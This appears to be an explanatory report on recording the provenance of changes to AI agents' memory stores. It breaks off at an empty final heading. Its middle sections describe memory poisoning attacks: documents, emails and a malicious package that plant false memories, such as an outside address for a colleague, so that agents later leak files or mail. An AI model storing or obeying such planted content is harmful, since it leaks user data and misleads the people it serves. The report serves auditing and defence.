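# Logging and provenance for changes to AI agents' memory, memory rules and embeddings

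## What an agent's memory is and what a record of changes contains

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a request, calls tools such as a search engine or an ordering system, reads the results, and continues over many steps. The model itself keeps nothing between sessions, so developers attach a memory store, a set of files or a database that holds information from earlier sessions. Software later adds parts of this information to the model's input, where it can determine what the agent does even months after it was stored. Each stored item, usually a short text with some metadata, is called a memory entry.

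Logging and provenance for agent memory means recording how an agent's memory store changes. An entry's provenance is the record of where it came from, who or what wrote it, and when. Ordinary databases raise similar questions, but the writer in an agent's store is often a language model. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes agent memory as editable text that the agents themselves maintain. A change to that text, to the rules for maintaining it or to the software that searches it may be a silent change, meaning one that leaves no record an auditor can find.

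Research so far has focused more on how agents store and retrieve memories than on how to audit them or undo bad entries. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sorts 435 works by the memory operations each one touches. Of these, 269 deal with retrieval, 200 with writing, 88 with auditing and 27 with rolling back the effects of a bad entry. The paper calls its collection a scoped map, not a census, so the counts suggest an imbalance but don't measure the whole field.

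### From a conversation to a later session

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a customer-service agent whose memory works like Memory Bank, a Google Cloud service for developers. On 3 March a customer types: "Nothing with penicillin, please. I came out in hives as a child and the doctor said never again."

Google Cloud's *Generate memories* describes the two operations that turn this into an entry. In extraction, a language model picks out information that fits a list of topics, such as personal details or preferences. In this case it produces the sentence "The customer is allergic to penicillin." In consolidation, the software looks for existing entries about the same customer and decides whether to update or delete any of them based on the new sentence. (More generally, consolidation means rewriting several stored items into fewer, more general ones.) Here, no earlier entry overlaps with the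 new sentence, so the service creates a new one. Google advises developers to run both operations in the background in production so that the conversation does not wait for the result.

The entry already leaves out the hives, the childhood and the doctor that the customer mentioned. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) defines agent memory as "a compact record distilled from earlier interactions", and distilling takes judgment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to trace what agents do, recommends that memory stores keep raw observations, extracted facts, inferred memories and revised memories separate. The penicillin entry falls between an extracted fact and an inferred memory, since the customer never used the word "allergic".

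To make the entry findable, an embedding model converts it into an embedding: a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents the text in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b* when one treats them as arrows:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. Arrows in the same direction score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. If each embedding had only two numbers, the penicillin allergy entry might be (0.8, 0.6), an entry about morning deliveries (−0.6, 0.8), and a new question (0.6, 0.8). The question would then score 0.96 against the allergy entry and 0.28 against the deliveries entry.

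That question arrives on 9 June: "My dentist wants me on amoxicillin, can you order it?" Amoxicillin is a penicillin, but the message doesn't contain that word, so a keyword search would miss the allergy entry. The software embeds the message and returns the entries with the closest embeddings, three by default according to Google Cloud's *Fetch memories*. The allergy entry is among them, so its text enters the model's input, and the agent sends the customer back to the dentist instead of placing the order. If the entry had ranked fourth, the agent would have had no warning. Engineers often measure this step with Recall@10, the share of a query's relevant documents that appear among the ten results returned.

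Some stored texts are standing instructions, such as "check for allergies before every order", which the agent loads and follows in every session without searching for them.

### Content, rules and embedding space

A pharmacist changes the entry's content by editing it to read "The customer is allergic to penicillin and to sulfa drugs." The software uses the same embedding model to compute a new embedding for that one sentence, and the rules for merging and deleting stay the same.

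A memory rule is an instruction or setting that governs what the software stores, merges, deletes or retrieves. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, calls compression and deletion policy choices. People make these choices and can later change them. The choice of model that consolidates memories is also a memory rule. The default model for generating memories is gemini-2.5-flash in Google Cloud's *Memory Bank を設定する*, an earlier Japanese edition of the service's setup guide, and gemini-3.5-flash in the newer English guide, *Set up Memory Bank*. The default embedding model is text-embedding-005 in both. Switching the generation model in this way leaves every stored sentence unchanged and every embedding valid, but the next merge may produce a different result.

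The embedding space is everything that makes two embeddings comparable: the model, its version, the number of dimensions, the input format, normalization (whether the software scales every list to length 1) and the distance measure. If the pharmacy replaces text-embedding-005 with another model and recomputes all its embeddings, the sentences and merging rules stay the same, but the allergy may now rank fourth for the dentist's amoxicillin. Memory Bank sorts by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, rather than by cosine. The two orders agree when all lists have length 1, because the squared distance then equals 2 − 2 cos(*a*, *b*), but they can differ when the lengths are unequal.

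An operator can change each of these settings separately, but changing one can affect how the others work. Consolidation in Memory Bank uses similarity search to find the entries that new information might update, so a new embedding model also affects which entries the service merges. A log that covers only edits to the text would then show the merge but not the change of embedding model that caused it.

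### Hashes, signatures, logs and tombstones

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash. An auditor who has the hash of a memory entry from March can therefore check in October whether the text has changed, without having kept a copy.

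A hash cannot reveal tampering by someone who can rewrite both the entry and the hash beside it. Detecting that requires a digital signature, which the writer computes from the data with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature for an altered text without the secret key. In *MemLineage* (2026), a proposed memory system, the signature covers every other field of the entry, including a hash of the source. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a similar entry and notes that it lets an auditor detect a modified text without trusting whoever runs the storage.

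In an append-only log, software can add new events but does not edit past ones. The penicillin entry would have one line for its creation and another for each later change. A log described as append-only could still be altered, so some systems add Merkle trees, which are structures of nested hashes, to expose later tampering. Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions of the agent-tracing systems they reviewed report neither signing nor tamper evidence. Without these protections, readers have to trust whoever holds the log not to have changed it.

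A tombstone is a marker that remains after an entry is deleted and records that the entry existed, without its content. Ding and colleagues also use the term for the duty to extend the deletion to the summaries and embeddings that the software derived from the entry. They note that an append-only history makes it harder to honor a request to forget, a conflict they consider unresolved.

Commercial services already offer parts of this. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, Memory Bank saves an immutable revision each time it creates or modifies an entry, including the sentence it extracted and the text after merging. When it deletes an entry, it adds a revision with empty text, which is close to a tombstone, but the entry's whole history stays accessible for at most 48 hours after the deletion. Other revisions expire after 365 days by default, and developers can switch revisions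 off for a single request. They can also optionally label a revision with the identifier of its source. Mem0, another supplier of memory software, documents a history record containing the conversation behind the change, the old and new text, the type of event (add, update or delete) and the time.

### What an auditor asks

In the pharmacy example, the customer mentions on 20 August that clarithromycin, an unrelated antibiotic, caused a slight stomach upset. That night the background process merges this with the older warning and writes, "The customer has had mild side effects from antibiotics." On 2 September the customer asks for amoxicillin again. The agent retrieves the merged sentence and places the order. Two days later, after a complaint, a pharmacist restores the warning by hand, and an auditor arrives in October.

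| Question | What a record must hold | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Which entries did the agent have before it when it decided? | The text or version of each entry it retrieved, with the time | The merged sentence about mild side effects |
| Who or what wrote the entry? | The author: a person, the agent or a background process | The consolidation process, on 20 August |
| From which source? | Identifiers of the conversations, documents or earlier entries | The March entry and the August conversation |
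| Under which rule? | The consolidating model, its instructions and the settings in force | The versions in force on 20 August |
| What did it replace? | The previous text | "The customer is allergic to penicillin" |
| What later depended on it? | Links from the entry to later entries and actions | The order of 2 September |

Lineage is the part of provenance that records which earlier entries an entry came from. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a memory system for groups of agents, stores links called written_by, observed_from and derived_from, which correspond fairly directly to the rows on author and source.

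An ordinary log of conversations and tool calls would mislead the October auditor. The log contains the customer's warning of 3 March and the amoxicillin order of 2 September, and the memory store contains the restored warning. The agent would therefore appear to have ignored the warning, but it did not have the warning on the day of the order.

The auditor has no record of the August merge, which ran after the chat had ended and so corresponds to no message or tool call. If the log keeps the full results of memory searches, the auditor can at least recover the sentence that the agent read before placing the order, but not how that sentence came about. Extraction may have failed in March, so that no allergy entry ever existed; an employee may have deleted the entry; or a merge may have overwritten it. Each explanation calls for a different repair. Rerunning the merge is little help in choosing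 between them, because language models do not reliably give the same output twice and the consolidating model may have changed since. Ding and colleagues make the general point that an audit can inspect only the current value if the system did not record provenance and the links from actions to entries.

Logging standards are beginning to cover memory. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does while it runs, has draft conventions for agents, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* builds them around agent calls. TrueFoundry, a vendor, reports that the drafts now also define memory operations and that their status is still "Development". The usefulness of a logged update still depends on which fields it records. If an event included the entry's identifier and the time but not the old text, the October auditor would learn little more than that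 the entry was updated on 20 August.

The row on later dependence is the hardest to fill. An auditor can establish from a log that the agent retrieved the merged sentence before it ordered the amoxicillin. But Wang and colleagues hold that one has to infer whether the agent would have acted differently with another sentence, for instance by replaying the run with the entry removed. The auditor should report the answer as an inference.

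### Integrity and truth

An entry has integrity if it is still as its writer wrote it. Hashes and signatures can check only integrity, not whether the entry is true. Suppose an allergy clinic tests the customer and finds no allergy; the childhood hives came from a virus. The March entry was false from the start, even though it was signed and never altered. If an administrator corrects it directly in the database, without going through the signing software, the entry will be true, but its signature will no longer verify.

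Provenance helps an auditor check whether an entry is true by leading back to its source, but only up to a point. As Wang and colleagues define it, a recorded derivation establishes that one text came from another, not that the rewriting was correct. The August merge could be traced correctly to two real conversations, and "mild" would still be wrong about the hives. Wang and colleagues also treat the sources an agent itself cites as the weakest kind of link. *Memory Is a Derivation* adds the opposite error, in which a sound entry can look unsupported because the writer cited only part of the history that supports it. If the merge had cited only the August chat, the plural in "antibiotics" would have seemed invented.

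The distinction matters most in memory poisoning, where an attacker gets false or hostile content into an agent's memory so that the agent acts on it later. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. The attacker does not need direct access to the database. If the agent reads a planted document and the memory service writes the entry as usual, the entry can have a valid signature, the correct time and an accurate link to its source.

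## False memories written from documents an assistant read

An attacker can plant a false memory using only a document that the user's assistant will read. In *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues call this attack sleeper memory poisoning and measure how often it works. The document leads the assistant to store an invented fact about the user, which has no effect until a later conversation touches on the same subject. In one example, an assistant reads a marketing page and stores that the user prefers a certain brand of drinks. In a more harmful example, it stores that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular outside address, so later exports could leak.

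### Written, retrieved, acted on

The study measures three steps separately. The writing rate is the share of attempts that leave an entry with the attacker's meaning in the memory store. The retrieval rate is the share of planted entries that the software brings up in a new conversation. The usage rate is the share of new conversations in which the assistant's behavior reflects the planted entry, counting only those where the entry was in the model's input. A language model judged the first and third steps.

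For the writing step, the researchers made 700 pairs, each with one document and one false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, code and patents. 500 of the false memories were about conversation (preferences, beliefs, the assistant's persona), and 200 were about actions, such as how an agent should use its tools. For the later steps, the researchers took 400 of these memories, removed the document and opened new sessions. Half of the requests in the new sessions were on a subject related to the planted memory, and the rest were unrelated.

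Each cell below gives the percentage for conversation, then the percentage for actions. The writing rates are for assistants that manage their own memory. The other two columns are for related requests, with a separate model choosing which memories to retrieve.

| Model | Written | Retrieved | Acted on, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 / 97.0 | 94 / 98 | 42 / 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 / 91.5 | 92 / 96 | 54 / 79 |
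| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 / 6.5 | 91 / 94 | 69 / 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 / 67.0 | 90 / 95 | 83 / 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 / 81.0 | 91 / 95 | 78 / 82 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 / 88.5 | 95 / 95 | 85 / 80 |

The range of 60 to 89% in the paper's abstract is the usage rate for actions. The introduction describes the same range as retrieval, but retrieval was higher. On unrelated requests, the software retrieved only 3 to 18% of the planted entries, and the assistants acted on only 0 to 17% of those retrieved. A planted memory therefore tends to go unused until someone asks about its subject.

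Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote far fewer false memories than the other models, and more often refused openly where others just ignored the planted text. But it was less cautious about its own memory than about the document. When a false memory about actions was already in its input, the model acted on that memory 60% of the time.

The writing rate also depends on the software around the model. When a separate memory manager decided what to keep, every model's rate fell. GPT-5.5's dropped from 99.8% to 75.0% for conversation and from 91.5% to 46.5% for actions. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer false memories with a memory setup in the style of Claude's or Gemini's, so an auditor who knows only which model was running can't tell how exposed the agent was to false memories.

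With all three steps combined, the attack succeeded in 41.0 to 73.9% of related conversations, depending on the model, and in 3.0 to 66.0% of related agent tasks. The 3% is presumably the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stored so few of the action memories. The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand in the public web versions of three assistants. The false memory appeared in 24 of 25 cases with ChatGPT, 24 with Claude and 22 with Kimi. They chose these attacks from ones that had already succeeded, so the counts show that the problem carries over to real products but don't measure how often it would occur there.

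### The same attack on other memory software

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, June 2026) reported an average attack success rate of 50.46% on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, using the team's own set of 3,240 test cases, MPBench. An attack counts as successful as soon as the false content is in memory, even if it never affects what the agent does. On average, 41.05% of the entries that reached memory changed the agent's behavior in a later session.

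Both averages combine very different results from the agents. OpenClaw stored the false content in 34.25% of cases and HERMES in 66.67%. The later effect occurred after 17.40% of OpenClaw's successful writes and 64.70% of HERMES's. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference must come from the agent software. HERMES stores information more readily. It also loads its memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. These are memory rules, as defined in the previous section. An operator who loosened them would make an agent easier to poison without editing any memory entries, so a log of edits to entries would not show the change. The study tested only one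 model, so how others would behave is unknown.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted content for longer. The benchmark, from November, links office, travel, banking and Slack tasks into sequences, with each task as its own session. The attacker's text appears once, in a tool's output during the first session, and the agent then continues its ordinary work. The researchers tested five memory systems. The table gives their results, in rounded percentages, for the newer model GPT-5.6-Luna and a basic version of the attack, on 93 sequences that each stay within one kind of work.

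| Memory system | Runs in which the content was stored | Later tasks in which it was retrieved | Later tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim | Runs with at least one such task | Retrievals that included copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 | 90 | 21 | 46 | 40 |
| Graphiti | 98 | 33 | 8 | 25 | 18 |
| Letta | 99 | 65 | 15 | 17 | 23 |
| Mem0 | 61 | 57 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Memora | 98 | 86 | 20 | 39 | 38 |

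Graphiti stored the content almost every time but returned it in only a third of later tasks. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the store held the attacker's text word for word, but Graphiti left that text out of the facts it extracted and returned to the agent. Without a log of retrievals, an investigator who looked at the store would have wrongly assumed that the agent had read the text.

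The last column matters most for cleanup. A copy here is either a new entry that a later session wrote with the attacker's content in it, or an older, harmless entry that a later session rewrote to include that content. In A-MEM, 40% of the retrievals of poisoned content included at least one copy, and 8% did not include the original entry, so deleting the original would not have prevented them. The benchmark keeps retrieved memories out of the text that goes back into memory after each session, so the spread can't be explained by retrieved entries simply being saved again.

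When Yang and colleagues had a language model refine the attack for each system, the share of later tasks affected rose in all five, reaching 46% in Letta. The share was lower when the researchers first loaded about 50 harmless conversations into memory, ranging from 0% in Letta to 5% in Memora over longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of work. The high rates from nearly empty memories therefore probably overstate the risk per task for an assistant that someone has used for a year, although 45% of the Memora runs in the longer sequences still had at least one affected task.

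### Why checking one session is not enough

Suppose a security tool monitors the session in which the assistant reads the document. The user asks for a summary and gets a correct one, so the only trace of the attack is a new memory entry that looks like an ordinary preference. A month later, the tool monitors a session in which the user asks for a file export. The request is harmless and the document is no longer present, but the assistant follows the entry as if it were the user's own wish. The tool would have to connect the two sessions to detect the attack, and nothing in the second session links it to the first unless the entry records its source.

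Pulipaka and colleagues point out that external memory managers such as Mem0 consolidate memories after the conversation, when the assistant has already read the hostile text. A filter on the assistant's replies can't stop a false memory from being written at that stage, because there is no reply to check.

Testing an agent immediately after an attack can underestimate or overestimate how often it will obey the planted text in later sessions. In *MemoryDojo*, the refined attack on Mem0 made the agent obey immediately in 10% of runs, but in at least one later session in 40%. For A-MEM, the figures were 19% and 71%. The basic attack on Letta and Mem0, however, worked immediately more often than it worked later.

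In a study of 2,614 simulated attack sequences, two types of attack, which the researchers call slow drift and backdoor triggering, similarly became visible only in later interactions and could get past evaluations that looked at individual steps. In some sequences, the agent's behavior looked more suspicious at one stage and less suspicious at the next, before the attack took hold. One of the researchers, who worked with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary, describes the study in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation. The study also covered chain poisoning and policy rewriting. The article doesn't define any of the four types, but going by the names, policy rewriting changes the rules an agent follows, and slow drift adds up from small changes.

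The article gives no success rates and names no models, so one can't compare its results with the percentages above. It does suggest a use for old versions of entries, if the software keeps them. An auditor can compare the text from March with the text from October, even when each change in between was too small to raise an alarm.

Some checks work earlier, when the assistant reads the document or writes the entry. Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the assistants not to form memories from outside content. One set of instructions, refined by an automatic search, cut Kimi K2.6's writing rate for conversation from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to those instructions. The rate stayed at zero for Claude and Gemini. Simpler instructions combined with marking outside content as untrusted kept Kimi's rate at about 3% even against the adapted attack,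 but DeepSeek V4-Pro still stored more than half of the false memories. A separate model that scans documents for planted text before the assistant reads them worked better.

Scanning is harder when the planted text contains no command. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network guide that describes re-entering credentials at an outside address as standard procedure for staying on the WiFi. An agent may store that as company policy. The most accurate of four existing detectors, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks with recognizable commands or similar signals and 43% of those without. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help. The sentence about the WiFi could be true if it came from the IT department, so a detector that checks only the sentence lacks the most important fact, its source. Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each entry came from, so that the software can give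 less weight to entries from untrusted sources or set them aside, but they did not test this.

### MemoryTrap

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps notes about the user's preferences and projects in memory files. The version that Cisco examined copied the first 200 lines of these files directly into the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before anything the user types. The model treated the notes as if the user had written them.

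The researchers built a software project whose installation changed these files. After the user asked Claude Code to set up the project and approved the installation, code in one of the packages overwrote the memory file of every project on the machine. It also changed a global setting so that text the attacker chose accompanied every later prompt, and it turned the memory feature back on if the user had switched it off. In this report's terms, the code replaced both memory entries and standing instructions, and the changes survived a restart.

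In the first test, the planted text was an instruction to begin each answer with a certain phrase, and the agent followed it. In the second, the planted text presented insecure practices as project requirements. When the researchers asked where to keep an API key (a password that one program uses to log in to another), the agent recommended a source file shared by the whole team and gave no warning.

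Cisco reported the flaw to Anthropic, which took user memories out of the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Cisco describes this as a significant reduction of the problem. The memory files no longer have the authority of basic instructions, but programs running under the user's account can still change them, and Anthropic told Cisco that this is intentional. Anthropic regards the user of the machine as fully trusted, including scripts that run as that user, and holds users responsible for checking the packages they install. Cisco's researchers later named the flaw MemoryTrap, as OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* recounts. (OWASP is an organization that publishes security guidance for software developers.)

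A log that the agent keeps of its own memory operations would contain no record of these entries, because a package script wrote them directly to the disk. The operating system would probably attribute the change to the user, since the script ran under the user's account, even though the user didn't write the entries. A hash of each memory file, stored somewhere the script can't reach, would at least have shown that the file had changed between two sessions.

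Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, warned in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that a poisoned entry can also reach other users and agents that share the memory. He recommended tracking where every memory came from and having a procedure for quickly quarantining bad entries.

### How common it is

Most of this evidence comes from researchers attacking test systems. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, an IT Pro article by O'Flaherty (2026), David Kasabji of the security company Conscia said planted facts are dangerous because the assistant may act on them weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. But a practitioner also said in that November article that attackers were not yet using the method widely.

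The evidence is better for a milder form. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant promotional memories. Most asked the assistant to remember a company as a trusted source, and they were behind buttons that offered to summarize a page. All 31 were real businesses rather than criminals, though some were in health and finance, where biased advice can do serious harm. Microsoft counted attempts, and it is unknown how many of them changed an assistant's memory. Microsoft notes that the results varied between assistants and over time.

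### One planted address, investigated twice

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested email attacks on five agent designs. On average, the agents stored about 98% of the planted content and acted on it about 60% of the time. In the leading example, an attacker writes in an email that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the new address and later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker.

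Suppose this happens at the head office of the pharmacy chain. On 4 May an area manager's assistant goes through her inbox and stores a false new address for her colleague Anna Keller. On 18 May the manager asks it to send Anna the draft of a supplier contract, and it uses that address. After that session the memory service writes another entry: "Contract drafts for Anna go to her outside account." A second draft goes to the same address on 2 June. On 15 June Anna asks why she hasn't received anything, and the company starts an investigation.

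In the first version, the memory store contains only the current text of each entry. The investigator sees the false address in the sent mail, searches the memory for it, and finds the entry written on 4 May, but the entry has no date. The investigator can't tell from it whether the manager dictated the address, the model garbled a real one, someone edited the database, or an outsider planted it. A search of the inbox could still find the email, unless somebody has deleted it. An address is easy to search for, but an entry saying that the manager trusts a certain supplier would contain no unusual string to look up.

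Microsoft advises users to delete memories they don't remember creating. The manager doesn't remember creating this one, but she doesn't remember creating most of the others either, because a background process wrote them. The investigator deletes the entry with the address but misses the one about the outside account, which doesn't contain the address. The next time the manager wants to send Anna a contract, the assistant retrieves that entry, looks up the outside account in the sent mail and uses it again. Clearing the whole memory would prevent this, but it would also delete every useful entry and the evidence. The investigator knows of two affected emails and can only guess whether the false address influenced anything else.

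In the second version, each entry records its source, the session that created it and what wrote it, and the service keeps a log of the entries each session retrieved. The investigator looks up the 18 May session and finds that it retrieved the address entry. The entry's source is a 4 May email from outside the company. The extraction process wrote the entry during an automatic pass through the inbox, in a session where the manager typed nothing. The address in the email exactly matches the stored one, so the model didn't garble it.

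The investigator can now search forward from the email to the entries and sessions it affected. The email produced a second entry, which nobody has complained about yet, stating that Anna approves invoices by email alone. The entry about the outside account came from the session of 18 May, which had retrieved the false address. The retrieval log also contains a session of 9 June in which the assistant gave the address to another colleague who asked for it. The investigator quarantines all three entries, restores Anna's old address from the previous version, warns the colleague and checks whether the same email reached other employees' assistants.

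Even so, somebody has to phone Anna to find out that the address is false. The entry about the outside account is also hard to trace to the email. If the service records only the conversation that an entry came from, the record will show a chat with the manager, whom the company trusts, and omit the email. The investigator found the entry by listing everything written to memory in sessions that had retrieved the false address. In a heavily used memory, that list would be long, and most of the entries would be harmless. A direct link from the new entry to the old one would shorten the search, and MemLineage is designed to preserve such links when an agent rewrites outside content in its own words.

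As in the amoxicillin case, the retrieval log also can't show which of the retrieved entries made the difference. *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes estimating, while the agent is running, how much each retrieved memory contributed to a change in behavior. The effect of an email address is obvious without this estimate, but if the planted memory were an opinion about a supplier, the investigator would need it to decide which of the manager's past orders to review.

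## Useful memories damaged by repeated consolidation

An agent's memory can go wrong even when nobody attacks it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* describes experiments in which language models consolidated correct, useful experiences into general lessons. The lessons often helped at first, but after many rounds of rewriting, some models did no better than with no memory, and some did worse.

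The usual software made all of these changes in the usual way, so a log that recorded only which software changed each entry, and when, would contain nothing suspicious.

### The same puzzles, all at once or one at a time

The clearest test uses puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle has pairs of small colored grids, before and after a change, and the model has to work out the rule behind the change and write a program that applies it. The researchers generated the puzzles themselves, so they knew the correct solutions and which of six families each puzzle belonged to. In one family the rule picks out the largest object in the grid, and in another the objects inside a frame.

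GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. It then wrote lessons from the same 19 puzzles and their correct solutions, and tried the puzzles again with the lessons in its input. In the one-pass version, the model consolidated all the solutions in a single update. In the streamed version, it updated its lessons after every puzzle and went through the whole set ten times. It solved all 19 puzzles with the one-pass lessons, but only 10 (52.6%) with the streamed lessons. Both versions used the same instructions for consolidating and solving, so the damage came from how the software divided up the updates.

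The paper's appendix gives the one-pass result as 18 of 19, but when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% for one pass and 55.8% for the stream. One-pass consolidation therefore did harm too, and the average gap was about 14 points instead of 47. The paper also reports its headline figure inconsistently. According to the abstract, GPT-5.4 "fails on 54%" of the puzzles, but according to the body, its accuracy falls *to* 54%. The body must be right, since the introduction puts the failures at 46%.

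The researchers also ran a larger test on the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs. It averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the stream and 38.5% after ten. The perfect score on the 19 puzzles therefore seems to have been partly luck. If GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 reliably, and they were among the 33, its average without memory would have been at least 79%. This makes the larger test the better evidence, and it still shows a loss of 20 points after ten passes.

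The average also understates the damage. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved each of the 33 puzzles at least once in ten runs. With the lessons from the first pass, it never solved 11 of them in ten runs, and after the tenth pass that number rose to 13. An operator who tracked only the average would have seen a drop of about three points after the first pass, within the normal variation between runs.

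### Shopping tasks and newer models

WebShop is a simulated online shop in which an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. One experiment there used Agent Workflow Memory, a method that turns records of earlier purchases into reusable procedures. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate was 0.64 with procedures drawn from 8 examples but 0.20 with procedures drawn from 128, the same as with no memory. In one of the larger memories, a single procedure had led the agent to keep clicking through to the next page of results instead of buying anything, and deleting it raised the success rate.

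The researchers gave four newer models full control over their own memory, including the ability to inspect, revise and delete entries, and tested each on 50 puzzles as its memory grew.

| Model | Solved without memory (%) | Best result with memory (%) | Result after 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

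Claude Sonnet 5 ended at 48%, compared with 40% without memory, so the paper's caption is wrong to say that every model ends at or below its level without memory. Some decline from the best result would be likely by chance alone, because the researchers picked out that result afterwards and each of the 50 puzzles is worth two percentage points. Comparing the first and last columns avoids this problem. By that measure, after a long period of managing their own memory, one model did better, one did the same and two did worse.

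Long inputs alone can't explain the decline. When the researchers padded the input to about 790,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) with unrelated puzzles, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each lost less than four points.

### One lesson rewritten three times

The paper identifies three ways consolidation damages a lesson. The model may group experiences that don't belong together, drop the conditions under which the lesson applies, or fit the lesson too closely to the few cases it has seen. A hypothetical lesson from the pharmacy chain's agent could be damaged in all three ways within a month.

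| Date | New experiences | Lesson after consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Four missed deliveries, one of them insulin | If a customer misses a delivery, book another for the next day. If the parcel needs refrigeration, have the courier return it to the branch overnight. |
| 8 April | Five parcels damaged on the way | If a delivery goes wrong, book another for the next day. If the parcel needs refrigeration, have the courier return it to the branch overnight. |
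| 15 April | Six missed deliveries, none needing refrigeration | If a delivery goes wrong, book another for the next day. |
| 22 April | Seven missed deliveries to office workers | If a delivery goes wrong, book another for the next day before 8 a.m. |

On 8 April the model treated damaged parcels like missed deliveries, so the courier will bring a broken bottle back the next day. On 15 April it dropped the condition about refrigeration because nothing in the new batch needed refrigerating, so the next parcel of insulin will be left in a van overnight. The early hour added on 22 April suits people who leave for the office at half past eight, but not a nurse who has just finished a night shift. Each version sounds like sensible advice and is based on real deliveries.

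All three errors occurred in the experiments. When the model could choose what to keep, it needed 568 puzzles before its memory held examples from all six families. When it had to consolidate after every eight puzzles, it often merged lessons from different families. In one run, after ten passes through 19 puzzles from all the families, the only lesson left was about finding a frame and hollowing out the objects inside it. GPT-5.4 then applied this lesson to a new puzzle that only required deleting every object of one color. It got none of the ten test grids right, although it had got all ten right without the lesson.

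To see how details disappear, the researchers had GPT-5-mini rewrite its memory 50 times while looking at one puzzle, whose rule was to recolor the largest object. The first version still mentioned "max size", but the last referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which is too vague to show what to measure. Training on a stream of puzzles from one family produced the third error, in which the model kept solving exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

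Consolidation can also produce lessons that were never true. In a run where GPT-5.4 received failed attempts as well as successful ones, two of the five lessons in its final memory described a rule that no puzzle contained. The researchers traced this rule to a line of code that recurred in the failed programs.

### What the outcome depended on

After 400 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 43.2% on new puzzles when it had to consolidate after each one, but 59.0% when it consolidated 32 at a time. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, lessons were better when the model consolidated each type of chore separately, and they deteriorated faster when each update mixed several types.

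The consolidating model may also matter. In another ALFWorld experiment, GPT-5.4 distilled 768 successful examples into ten lessons. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, then rewrote the memory 200 times, each time with six more examples of the same kind. With the original lessons, a third model, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 41 of 48 chores. After the 200 rewrites it completed 22, close to the 19 it completed with no memory. Two smaller Qwen models improved over the first 20 rewrites, then fell back to about their no-memory scores.

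An early version of this memory included the advice that an object can be cooled with one command at the fridge, without putting it inside first. After 200 rewrites, none of the 38 entries kept that advice as a separate point. Two entries were identical, and another contained advice to always light the target with a desk lamp, which matters in only one of the six types of chore. The researchers didn't have GPT-5.4 continue the same updates for comparison, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the weaker model from the effect of repeated rewriting. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for consolidation would still be making the same kind of change.

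To find out which part of an update causes the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could read and change when it consolidated one puzzle at a time.

| What the model could do when consolidating | Solved after 400 puzzles (%) |
|---|---|
| See and rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2 |
| See earlier lessons, but only add new ones | 50.0 |
| See earlier lessons, add and delete, but not rewrite | 64.0 |
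| Only add lessons, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0 |
| No consolidation: the original solutions kept as they were | 76.6 |

The table only partly supports the paper's claim that rewriting existing entries is the most damaging single step. Banning both rewriting and deletion gained 6.8 points, no more than the typical variation between runs. Hiding the earlier lessons as well gained another 20. The model seems to have carried old mistakes into new lessons simply because it could see the old lessons. With eight puzzles per update, however, hiding the earlier lessons no longer helped, so this effect also depends on the update schedule.

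### What a record of consolidation has to contain

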